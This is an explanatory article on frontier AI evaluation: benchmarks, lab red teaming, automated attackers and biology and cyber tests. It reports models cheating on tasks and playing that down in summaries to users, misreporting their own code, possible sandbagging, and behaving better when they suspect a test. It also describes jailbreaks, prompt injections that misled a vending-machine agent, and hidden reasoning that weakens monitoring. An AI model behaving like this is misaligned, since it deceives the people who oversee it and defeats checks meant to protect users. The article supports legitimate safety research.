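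Some benchmarks check for cheating as part of the scoring. In ExploitGym, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It gets credit only if it retrieves a secret string and an AI judge confirms that the attack used the intended flaw. Reasoning traces can also help reveal cheating. When UK AISI asked Sol for impossibly good scores on machine-learning tasks, the model often described its strategy as cheating in its reasoning, but played down or omitted the cheating in its summary for the user.

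A model's account of its work can still mislead reviewers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick study, which peralice calls tentative, that tested Fable 5.2, a Claude model, on a benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating. An automated grader flagged some of the model's solutions. At first peralice thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work seemed honest, but Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its own code in ways that materially changed what the solutions did.

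### Leaked answers

A score is also too high if the model has already seen the answers. Test questions or close variants can end up in training data, and an agent with a web browser may find them during the test. OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench for this reason. It recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

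OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, was designed to avoid the problem. Scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. They then introduced realistic errors for the model to find. A model can't answer the resulting 156 questions by recalling a published protocol, although the questions could leak later if OpenAI or its partners handled them carelessly.

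A developer could also inflate a score without access to the questions, by training a model on very similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about METR's original suite, notes that METR had published descriptions of many of its tasks. Only a few of the tasks took people between two and four hours, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. A company that trained a model on such contests might therefore raise the model's time horizon by more than its general ability improved. The post offers no proof that any company did this. METR's current, larger suite should make it harder.

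### Refusals and broken tasks

A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. Testers can avoid this problem by using a helpful-only model, or they can adjust the score for refusals, which can change it substantially.

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological threat. The indicative threshold is 80%, based on experts' most common answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right, so the scoring rule alone determined whether the model was above the threshold. Counting every refusal as right almost certainly overstates what a model knows, but for a safety decision, overstating is better than understating.

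SecureBio corrects for refusals differently, by scoring models only on the questions they answer. On two of its biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but outperformed a newer, unreleased model on the rest, so their raw scores would have been misleading. The corrected scores can also mislead, because the questions a model refuses may be harder or easier than the ones it answers. This could change the scores a lot when up to 90% of the answers are missing.

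Broken tasks can give a capable model a low score. A task may have a wrong answer key, a missing file or a grading rule that the instructions don't mention. OpenAI replaced OPQA, one of its tests of AI research ability, for GPT-5.6 after finding that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

Other defects raise scores. For example, a coding task's files may include the project's history, which contains the correct solution. The basic check for both kinds of defect is to inspect the tasks and samples of the model's attempts. It also helps to have a person complete a task under the same conditions, as METR does for many of its tasks.

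### Harness and budget

Even when a test is sound and the model cooperates, the result depends on the harness, the software around the model. A long task can produce more text than a model can use at once. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, GPT-5.5 performed better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the information relevant to the task as the record grows. A harness that saves the agent's progress and retries failed actions can also let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler harness.

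A capability score also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a model is allowed to use. UK AISI ran models on its own cyber ranges with limits of 10 million and 100 million tokens. The higher limit improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the test did not find the most the models could do.

OpenAI therefore describes such a score as a lower bound. If a model breaks into a simulated network without cheating, the tester knows it can do so. A model that fails with the tester's harness, budget and instructions might still succeed for an attacker with better software, more money or more patience. This reasoning depends on having checked for cheating and leaked answers, which could raise a score above the model's real ability.

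OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success where a model can make repeated attempts. If every attempt costs $c$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose an attempt costs $200 and succeeds 5% of the time. A success then costs $4,000 on average, which would be cheap for a criminal who expects to steal millions. But failed attempts in a real attack might alert the defenders, so this calculation applies best when the attacker can practise privately.

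To find out which of two models is more capable, testers should usually give both the same tools and budget, even if more elicitation would raise one model's score. Otherwise, the difference in scores may come from the harnesses rather than the models. METR's time horizons are mainly a comparison of this kind. METR uses a small set of standard harnesses, which makes the trend easier to interpret but may understate what a determined user could get from the newest model with a harness built for it.

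### OpenAI's harness as a common floor

OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its coding agent. It calls this a "common floor", meaning that evaluators can also use other harnesses but shouldn't rely only on a bare connection to the model when customers will have something better. OpenAI also sends evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models.

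There is a good case for testing with Codex because it is close to what many users will have, and a model that looks safe only without it isn't safe in practice. Codex can also help testers build stronger attacks. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a custom harness that repeatedly applied their method of bypassing the safeguards over a long task. The method worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. Tests with single prompts could have understated the weakness.

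The drawback is that evaluators come to depend on the company they are evaluating. OpenAI decides how Codex works and when it changes, so an update could change a score even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI also knows its models better than anyone, but it has an interest in results that allow a release. A tester with only two weeks could easily end up trying only the recommended set-up, and a score meant as a minimum estimate of the model's capability would then be treated as the maximum.

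A score's dependence on the harness matters most when testers compare models from different companies. OpenAI suggests that the open-source command-line version of Codex could serve as a fixed harness for coding agents from different developers. Testers can inspect its code, but OpenAI presumably develops it with its own models in mind, so a rival's model might score lower for reasons that have little to do with ability.

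On balance, the floor is worth having for capability tests of OpenAI's own models if evaluators also use a harness they control and publish both results. A large difference between the two would show that the score depends heavily on the harness. METR received a guide to setting up Codex for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the record cheating rate it reported came from its own ReAct harness, which let it compare Sol with earlier models.

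### Sandbagging

No harness can fully correct for a model that deliberately does badly. A model might do this if it expected a high score to delay its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by putting it in situations where it understood that high scores could have these consequences. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another.

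Apollo then read the reasoning traces. GPT-5.5 showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, and in 0% of the control samples. It may therefore have answered honestly because it suspected that Apollo was testing its honesty. Its accuracy was so high that it must also have answered almost perfectly in the samples without such signs. That is some reassurance, though a model can suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning.

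The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI reports that Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol's accuracy didn't drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. Apollo cautions that the lower rate of voiced awareness could mean Sol is less aware of being tested or that its awareness is less visible. METR's evaluation is slight evidence for the second explanation, because METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in the same model, though on different tasks.

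METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI and outside testers could detect cheating and concealment, they would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A very deceptive model could produce the same results as a well-behaved one.

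### Evaluation awareness in late 2026

Newer models show more awareness of being tested. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to the system card as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in a UK AISI test.

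These figures show how often models are aware that they are being tested, but readers also need to know how that awareness affects the result. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

Experiments can help answer this by changing what a model believes about its situation. peralice added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single, rather obvious trap, so it can't establish how Fable 5.2 behaves in general. It does suggest that some models now cheat less when they know someone is measuring their behaviour.

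Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result at OpenAI. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test improved its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose worsened it substantially.

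The two studies may be more compatible than they look. The line peralice added also revealed the test's purpose by mentioning agent behaviour. If models respond mainly to what they think a tester wants, a wrong guess could distort a score even when the model doesn't intend to deceive. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol was completely mistaken about the purpose of one sandbagging test in about 70% of samples.

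OpenAI checks for this by having another model read Sol's reasoning for signs that Sol is thinking about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. These signs were most common in tests with impossible coding tasks and very rare when OpenAI had Sol continue real conversations and coding sessions from earlier models. Real material therefore seems to make a test less recognisable, but it can't replace many dangerous-capability tests, because nobody has real conversations in which a user successfully builds a biological weapon.

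Most of these checks depend on reasoning traces, which are becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long traces.

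The European Union's code of practice already requires developers to allow for some of this uncertainty by using elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging and by including safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable (Apollo Research, 2026). If testers can no longer see why a model failed a task, developers will need wider margins.

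## Expert red teaming organised by the labs

Timed tasks and question sets can only measure abilities that someone has thought to test. A new model may do things that nobody anticipated, especially if people use it in a new way, such as talking to it instead of typing. To look for such surprises, developers ask experts in particular fields to try the model and report what goes wrong. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) explains how OpenAI organises this work.

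### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that the choice of experts introduced biases, which probably influenced how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. OpenAI's open call for its red-teaming network in September 2023 was broader, listing 26 fields of interest and giving priority to a geographically varied membership. Some of the fields, such as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, are closely related to severe harm, but many others, including anthropology, education and finance, are more useful for finding everyday problems with a product.

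OpenAI's selection criteria included proven expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety, no conflicts of interest and fluency in more than one language. It also wanted people from varied backgrounds and under-represented groups, and did not require technical ability.

Members work under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI pays them for the time they spend on each project. Joining doesn't entitle anyone to test a particular model. The minimum commitment of five to ten hours a year may be enough for a chemist to notice dangerous advice, but it is probably too short for a sustained attack on a model's safeguards.

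Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI suggested it might reopen them, but its page for the network still listed them as closed in November 2026. The network seems to have stayed in use for at least a year after the first intake. GPT-4o's outside testers in 2024 reported expertise in the same 26 fields, which suggests OpenAI found at least some of them through the network. OpenAI's December 2024 notice *Early access for safety testing* lists the network as part of the company's testing before release, and its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the network as "extensive".

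The status of OpenAI's red-teaming network since February 2025 is less clear. In a November 2025 overview of its outside testing, OpenAI mentioned "structured red teaming efforts" but did not name the network. For its main 2026 releases, the company used four private red-teaming organisations to attack its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how many members the network had, either at its launch or in the 2025 documents.

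OpenAI also recruits testers through prize competitions. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five prohibited biology questions. The company invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and accepted new applications. That list may overlap with the network, but a bounty pays testers for success rather than for their time. It therefore gives them little reason to report a vague worry, which might be the first sign of an unfamiliar problem.

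According to VentureBeat, Anthropic released red-teaming guidelines after Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had released theirs. A published method doesn't show whether a company keeps a standing group of outside testers, hires them for each release or relies mainly on its own staff. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents was a single exercise by an outside organisation. Ahmad and colleagues note that Google had its own AI red team by 2023. OpenAI has combined its network with internal teams and specialist firms.

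OpenAI points out that firms that have worked on several launches already know its policies and safeguards, so they don't have to start from scratch with each model. The risk of using the same testers repeatedly is that they keep looking for the kinds of weakness they have found before. OpenAI recognised the value of variety when it designed the network, and planned to emphasise new perspectives in later projects.

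### A campaign from start to finish

OpenAI calls each red-teaming project a campaign. A campaign starts with questions about what could cause harm, who could be harmed and who or what would be responsible. In cybersecurity, for example, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking whether a model meaningfully changes the speed, cost or expertise involved in an attack. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know what the model should be able to do. Outside experts then refine or add to those priorities.

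These questions determine whom OpenAI recruits. For GPT-4, it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias.

GPT-4o raised new questions because it could listen and reply in speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes its work with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and test the safeguards as OpenAI developed them, with particular attention to audio.

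OpenAI also has to choose which version of the model to provide. An early version without safeguards can show what the model can do, while a nearly finished one shows whether the safeguards work. The GPT-4o campaign used both. In March 2024, ten people began testing an early version one exchange at a time. Thirty people then tested a version with some safeguards, and 65 tested later versions with better safeguards. In the final phase, which ended in late June, 65 people held real-time conversations with near-final versions through the iPhone app.

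When OpenAI wants to discover unfamiliar risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. In a more structured campaign, it may specify the threat model and how to present the results. The interface also affects what testers find. A direct connection to the model lets them run many prompts automatically, while the finished product shows them what a customer would experience. OpenAI has also built a tool that displays several answers to the same prompt side by side. GPT-4o's testers used an internal tool for the first three phases, then the app.

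OpenAI asks red teamers to document each problem, usually by saving the prompt and the response. They typically also note the type of problem, rate the risk (for instance as low, medium or high) and explain the rating. The explanation matters because two experts may use "high" differently.

During the GPT-4o campaign, the model occasionally started imitating the user's voice without being asked. Someone testing only the written transcript would have missed this, because the words themselves could be acceptable.

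After a campaign, OpenAI has to decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, it may write a new one or change how it wants the model to behave. The voice problem was related to a known danger, that a model able to copy voices could help with fraud. But Ahmad and colleagues explain that it was also a fault in the product, because the assistant should keep the voice OpenAI has given it.

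OpenAI addressed the problem by training GPT-4o on examples that used only the approved voices and by adding a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it and blocks any other voice. It then used data from the campaign to help develop a repeatable test. The samples included other approved voices, human recordings and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt.

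OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in this test. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false. That proportion could be higher in real use, where imitations are rarer than in the test. OpenAI acknowledged that its system might cut off more non-English conversations than necessary. The underlying weakness remained, so OpenAI depended on the classifier to stop the model from imitating users.

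The test lets OpenAI check for the same fault in future versions without recruiting 100 people again. But it could miss a different fault in the model's speech, so new kinds of model still need open-ended testing.

### What red teamers have found

Some of the clearest findings are gaps in safeguards. Red teamers got past DALL·E 2's filters for sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like the prohibited content without naming it, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before releasing the model. Open-ended testing of DALL·E 3 found further ways to produce sexual images, as well as gaps in the protections against self-harm imagery and misleading pictures.

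OpenAI turned some of the DALL·E 3 findings into automated tests by having GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red teamers'. DALL·E 3 uses a language model to process users' requests before it generates an image, so OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that language model refused each bad request or rewrote it acceptably. This produced a much larger test from a few human-written prompts, but it covered only the kinds of problem the red teamers had found.

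Red teamers can also discover abilities that nobody was looking for. GPT-4's testers found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Ahmad and colleagues report that this led OpenAI to test whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a message so that another model could read it. Models that can exchange hidden messages would be harder for people to monitor.

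Other assignments depend more on expert judgement. For o1, a family of models that reason at length before answering, scientists assessed how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety. A mistake in a protocol may be obvious only to someone who has done similar work. Ahmad and colleagues describe this assignment without giving the scientists' conclusions, so it illustrates what experts can contribute but doesn't show how dangerous o1 was. The biology panels that OpenAI used for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent took this kind of expert testing further.

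As models became able to act on a user's behalf, red teamers started looking for security flaws in the whole product. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks online. The centre's specialists used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version.

By 2026 much of the outside red teaming that OpenAI reported had narrowed to finding universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. OpenAI worries most about these in cybersecurity because a serious attack could involve dozens or hundreds of steps, and needing a new jailbreak for each step would slow the attacker down.

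Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month. OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything they found before launch. UK AISI also ran several rounds of tests on the safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing attacks, and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

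The results for GPT-6 Astra in September looked better. OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreaks that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make the model do things that OpenAI's policies prohibit and still do them well. A jailbreak that produced a few prohibited answers but made the model incompetent might not have counted.

The outside firms' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak did not mean that none existed. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company then mitigated those jailbreaks. The difference may be due more to access than to skill. OpenAI's internal red teamers could use the model's reasoning traces and the company's confidential safeguard policies, while the outside firms saw which parts of the safeguards had blocked their attempts.

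### Automated red teaming

Human red teaming is slow and produces far too few examples for training a model to resist attacks. Automated red teaming uses one AI model to attack another. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that early versions tended either to repeat attacks already known to work or to invent new ones that didn't.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by separating the choice of goal from the attack. First, a language model suggests many things that ChatGPT shouldn't help with, such as stealing a car. A second model then learns by trial and error to get ChatGPT to help with each one. It earns a reward when an attack succeeds and an additional reward when the attack differs from its earlier attempts, so repeating a single trick earns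 less.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which the company trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting those attacks and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

GPT-Red is particularly good at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI compared it with human red teamers on a copy of an existing prompt-injection challenge. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

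GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

These results strongly support using machines to search for known types of failure. They are weaker evidence that machines can discover new types, because OpenAI specified what GPT-Red could control and what counted as success. Reporting that a model had started imitating the user's voice, for example, would not help an automated attacker achieve a goal such as stealing data. GPT-Red can still discover new ways to achieve a given goal. An early version found a class of attacks that used fake reasoning traces and succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reduced the rate to below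 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Automation has also taken over much of the repetitive work in testing safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of running one of the specialised chips for about 80 years. To measure how useful an attacker would find the best one, the company ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Test condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
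|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak and no blocking | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak and the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak and improved safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability, so it could have been valuable to an attacker. OpenAI's improvements stopped it completely on this test, but UK AISI found other jailbreaks that worked on the same model.

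A model may also learn to resist a particular attacker without becoming much safer in general. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train Sol. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training. Astra resisted between 91.5% and 98.3% of the attacks in each of five categories.

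Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in attacking AI systems, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using 1,810 selected prompt injections. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was harder to attack in these tests, but a persistent attacker would still sometimes succeed.

### What the findings can establish

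A single reproducible example from red teaming can be enough to prove that a problem exists. This is especially useful when there is no established test, as with GPT-4o's voice. But OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) acknowledges that red teaming alone can't determine how likely a model is to cause harm, or how severe the harm would be. The testers' risk ratings therefore don't measure the danger, but they help OpenAI decide which findings to examine first.

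Red-team results don't measure how common a problem is, because testers deliberately look for failures. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of jailbreak attempts involving high-risk biology. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI had instructed attacking models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, and ran the test without the additional safeguards that protect the public version.

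Estimating how often a failure occurs requires a representative sample. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model continue past ChatGPT conversations and used an automated grader to count policy violations. From this, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. This method is much better for measuring common problems, but it would probably miss a rare attack that no user had tried yet.

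Failure to find a problem is also hard to interpret. Suppose a tester examines $n$ conversations chosen at random and finds no failures. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 conversations, the limit is about 0.3%. Red teamers choose their prompts instead of drawing them at random, so the formula doesn't apply to their work. If skilled people search for a month and find nothing, that is some evidence that any remaining flaws are hard to find, but it puts no numerical limit on how many there are.

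Ahmad and colleagues list several other limitations. The results can quickly become outdated because developers often change models after release. Campaigns are expensive, which is one reason to turn the findings into automated tests. Testers may suffer psychological harm from thinking like attackers and reading disturbing material, so they need fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. A new jailbreak could help criminals if it leaked. People who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

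The paper also calls for outsiders to set risk thresholds, and for ways to hold developers accountable for the problems red teamers find. OpenAI has mostly kept these decisions for itself. Outside experts in its campaigns can report that something seems dangerous, but the company decides whether it breaks a policy and what to do about it.

The most serious limitation for dangerous-capability testing may be that the work gets harder as models improve. Almost anyone can recognise a violent image, but judging whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus takes specialist knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues expect the knowledge needed to keep rising. Automated attackers can produce more answers, but experts still have to judge whether those answers would work.

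## Specialist tests for biological and cyber misuse

Biology and hacking both need specialist testers, but for different reasons. A computer can often check whether a cyberattack has worked, so specialists mainly build realistic targets and judge what a successful attack on them would mean outside the test. In biology, the most direct test would be whether someone could make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Nobody can responsibly run that test, so specialists have to devise safe substitutes and judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. They also have to recognise what is too dangerous to publish, and SecureBio withholds such material from its reports.

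### Testing with and without safeguards

A model tested without safeguards may complete tasks that the protected version refuses. In one task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model had to get past the checks that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A helpful-only version of Sol usually found a known method that defeated one commercial screening program, although SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for a criminal in practice. A version that still had its refusal training would not attempt the task.

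A model's abilities matter even when the public version refuses to use them, because someone may get past the safeguards and because developers loosen them for vetted customers. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw) with its normal safeguards, and 92% with the settings OpenAI offers to selected security teams.

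Switching off one layer of protection at a time also helps. In October 2026, SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without its external filters and found that the model itself rarely refused the DNA-screening task. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Variants with all safeguards in place had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness in the model.

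### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements, from which the model must select all the true ones. The questions cover methods that have legitimate uses but could also help someone do harm, and SecureBio leaves out overtly hazardous material. Many draw on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work.

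The test gives no partial credit. Suppose a model judges each of $n$ statements correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole question right is

$$P = q^n$$

With six statements, a model that gets about 78% of them right would score 22%, and one that gets about 90% right would score roughly 55%. Statements in the same question are related, so real scores won't follow this formula exactly, but it shows how a moderate difference in knowledge can produce a large difference in scores.

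The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. In April 2026, an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen only one other model do this, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table below compares SecureBio's results for three OpenAI models on the VCT and two other sets of questions. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is similar to the VCT but focuses on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Bio requires written answers to questions that only a handful of specialists could answer.

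| Test | GPT-5.5 (early version) | GPT-5.6 Sol (best set-up) | GPT-6 Astra (refusals excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 68.4% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% | 68.3% | 61.6% |

Astra set a record on the VCT but did worse than Sol on the other two tests. Its lead on the VCT is uncertain, because when OpenAI ran the test itself, Sol scored 55.5% and Astra 55.8%, or 63.1% if Astra's refusals counted as correct. The size of Sol's large gain on World-Class Bio depends partly on which GPT-5.5 result is the baseline, since that model scored 59.7% in OpenAI's later comparison. SecureBio again found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra, with no distinct increase in biological ability.

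Results on other question sets are less dramatic. In an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, OpenAI introduces serious errors into published laboratory procedures, describes the result and asks the model how to fix the procedure. The threshold, again the 80th percentile for experts, is 54%. Sol scored 43.5%, and Astra reached only 45.4% even with refusals counted as correct. The lack of multiple-choice options does not by itself explain these scores, because Sol beat the expert threshold by 48.0% to 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, where models also write their own answers. Whether a model outperforms experts therefore depends on which experts and which questions the tester chose.

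### SecureBio's assessments of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 before its release. Besides the question sets, it gave the model longer tasks that required software, such as writing code for a laboratory robot or using specialised AI tools to design proteins. GPT-5.5 often refused the protein-design tasks, but its refusals were not always effective. In one planning task, it began every run by declining to help, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" that met much of the original request. Counting refusals alone would therefore have overestimated the protection.

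Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours talking to early versions of the model. They found that it would discuss concepts but tended to withhold practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the model could help a novice, but that an experienced scientist might still benefit from its advice on research direction and design tools. The testers could sometimes weaken a refusal by making a request sound benign, but they did not systematically try to break the safeguards.

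In the conversations, GPT-5.5 also occasionally drew unsupported conclusions from a paper and kept defending them until an expert pointed out the error, which a novice might never have noticed.

Sol did better than any previously tested model on three of SecureBio's four question sets. It also rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, recovering on average 82% of their original performance. SecureBio's experts concluded that Sol could give other experts meaningful help, though a person still had to supply judgement and perspective. OpenAI adds that laboratory scientists with little computational experience were among those who stood to gain.

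SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards separately, after a limited release, with BioTIER, a set of prompts used to check whether a model refuses high-risk requests and answers harmless ones. Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. Astra later answered 95.3% of the harmless prompts and refused 82.9% of the high-risk ones. OpenAI notes that responses other than refusals can vary widely in risk, so Astra's responses to the remaining 17% were not necessarily all dangerous.

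### Expert ratings of help to a novice

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns people with basic technical training. Specialists tried to estimate what such people could do by probing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, since question sets and conversations with virologists do not measure this. They rated how much the helpful-only model would help a novice, and told OpenAI where it gave substantial help with a particular step and where it offered only a summary.

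OpenAI wanted to know whether either model could bring a motivated novice materially closer to doing the work competently. It included the ratings in its overall assessment of each model before release. Its overview of the method doesn't give the scores, so the exercise is more useful as an example of the approach than as evidence about these two models.

Experts are good at spotting flawed instructions, but they find it harder to imagine not knowing what they know, so their ratings could be too high or too low. An expert asks precise questions and silently corrects small errors, which could make the model seem more helpful than a novice would find it. An expert may also have forgotten how many simple things a beginner needs to ask about, and so undervalue an explanation of the basics.

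UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests a partial remedy of testing models with prompts from recorded conversations between real novices and models. It also notes that expert testers usually try each scenario only once, so a single lucky or unlucky answer can affect the result.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Watching novices work is the best way to find out whether a model helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that did this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and typically were short or involved ten people or fewer.

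The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers set five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they used a virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. Of the 153 participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

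The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference chance could easily explain (P = 0.759).

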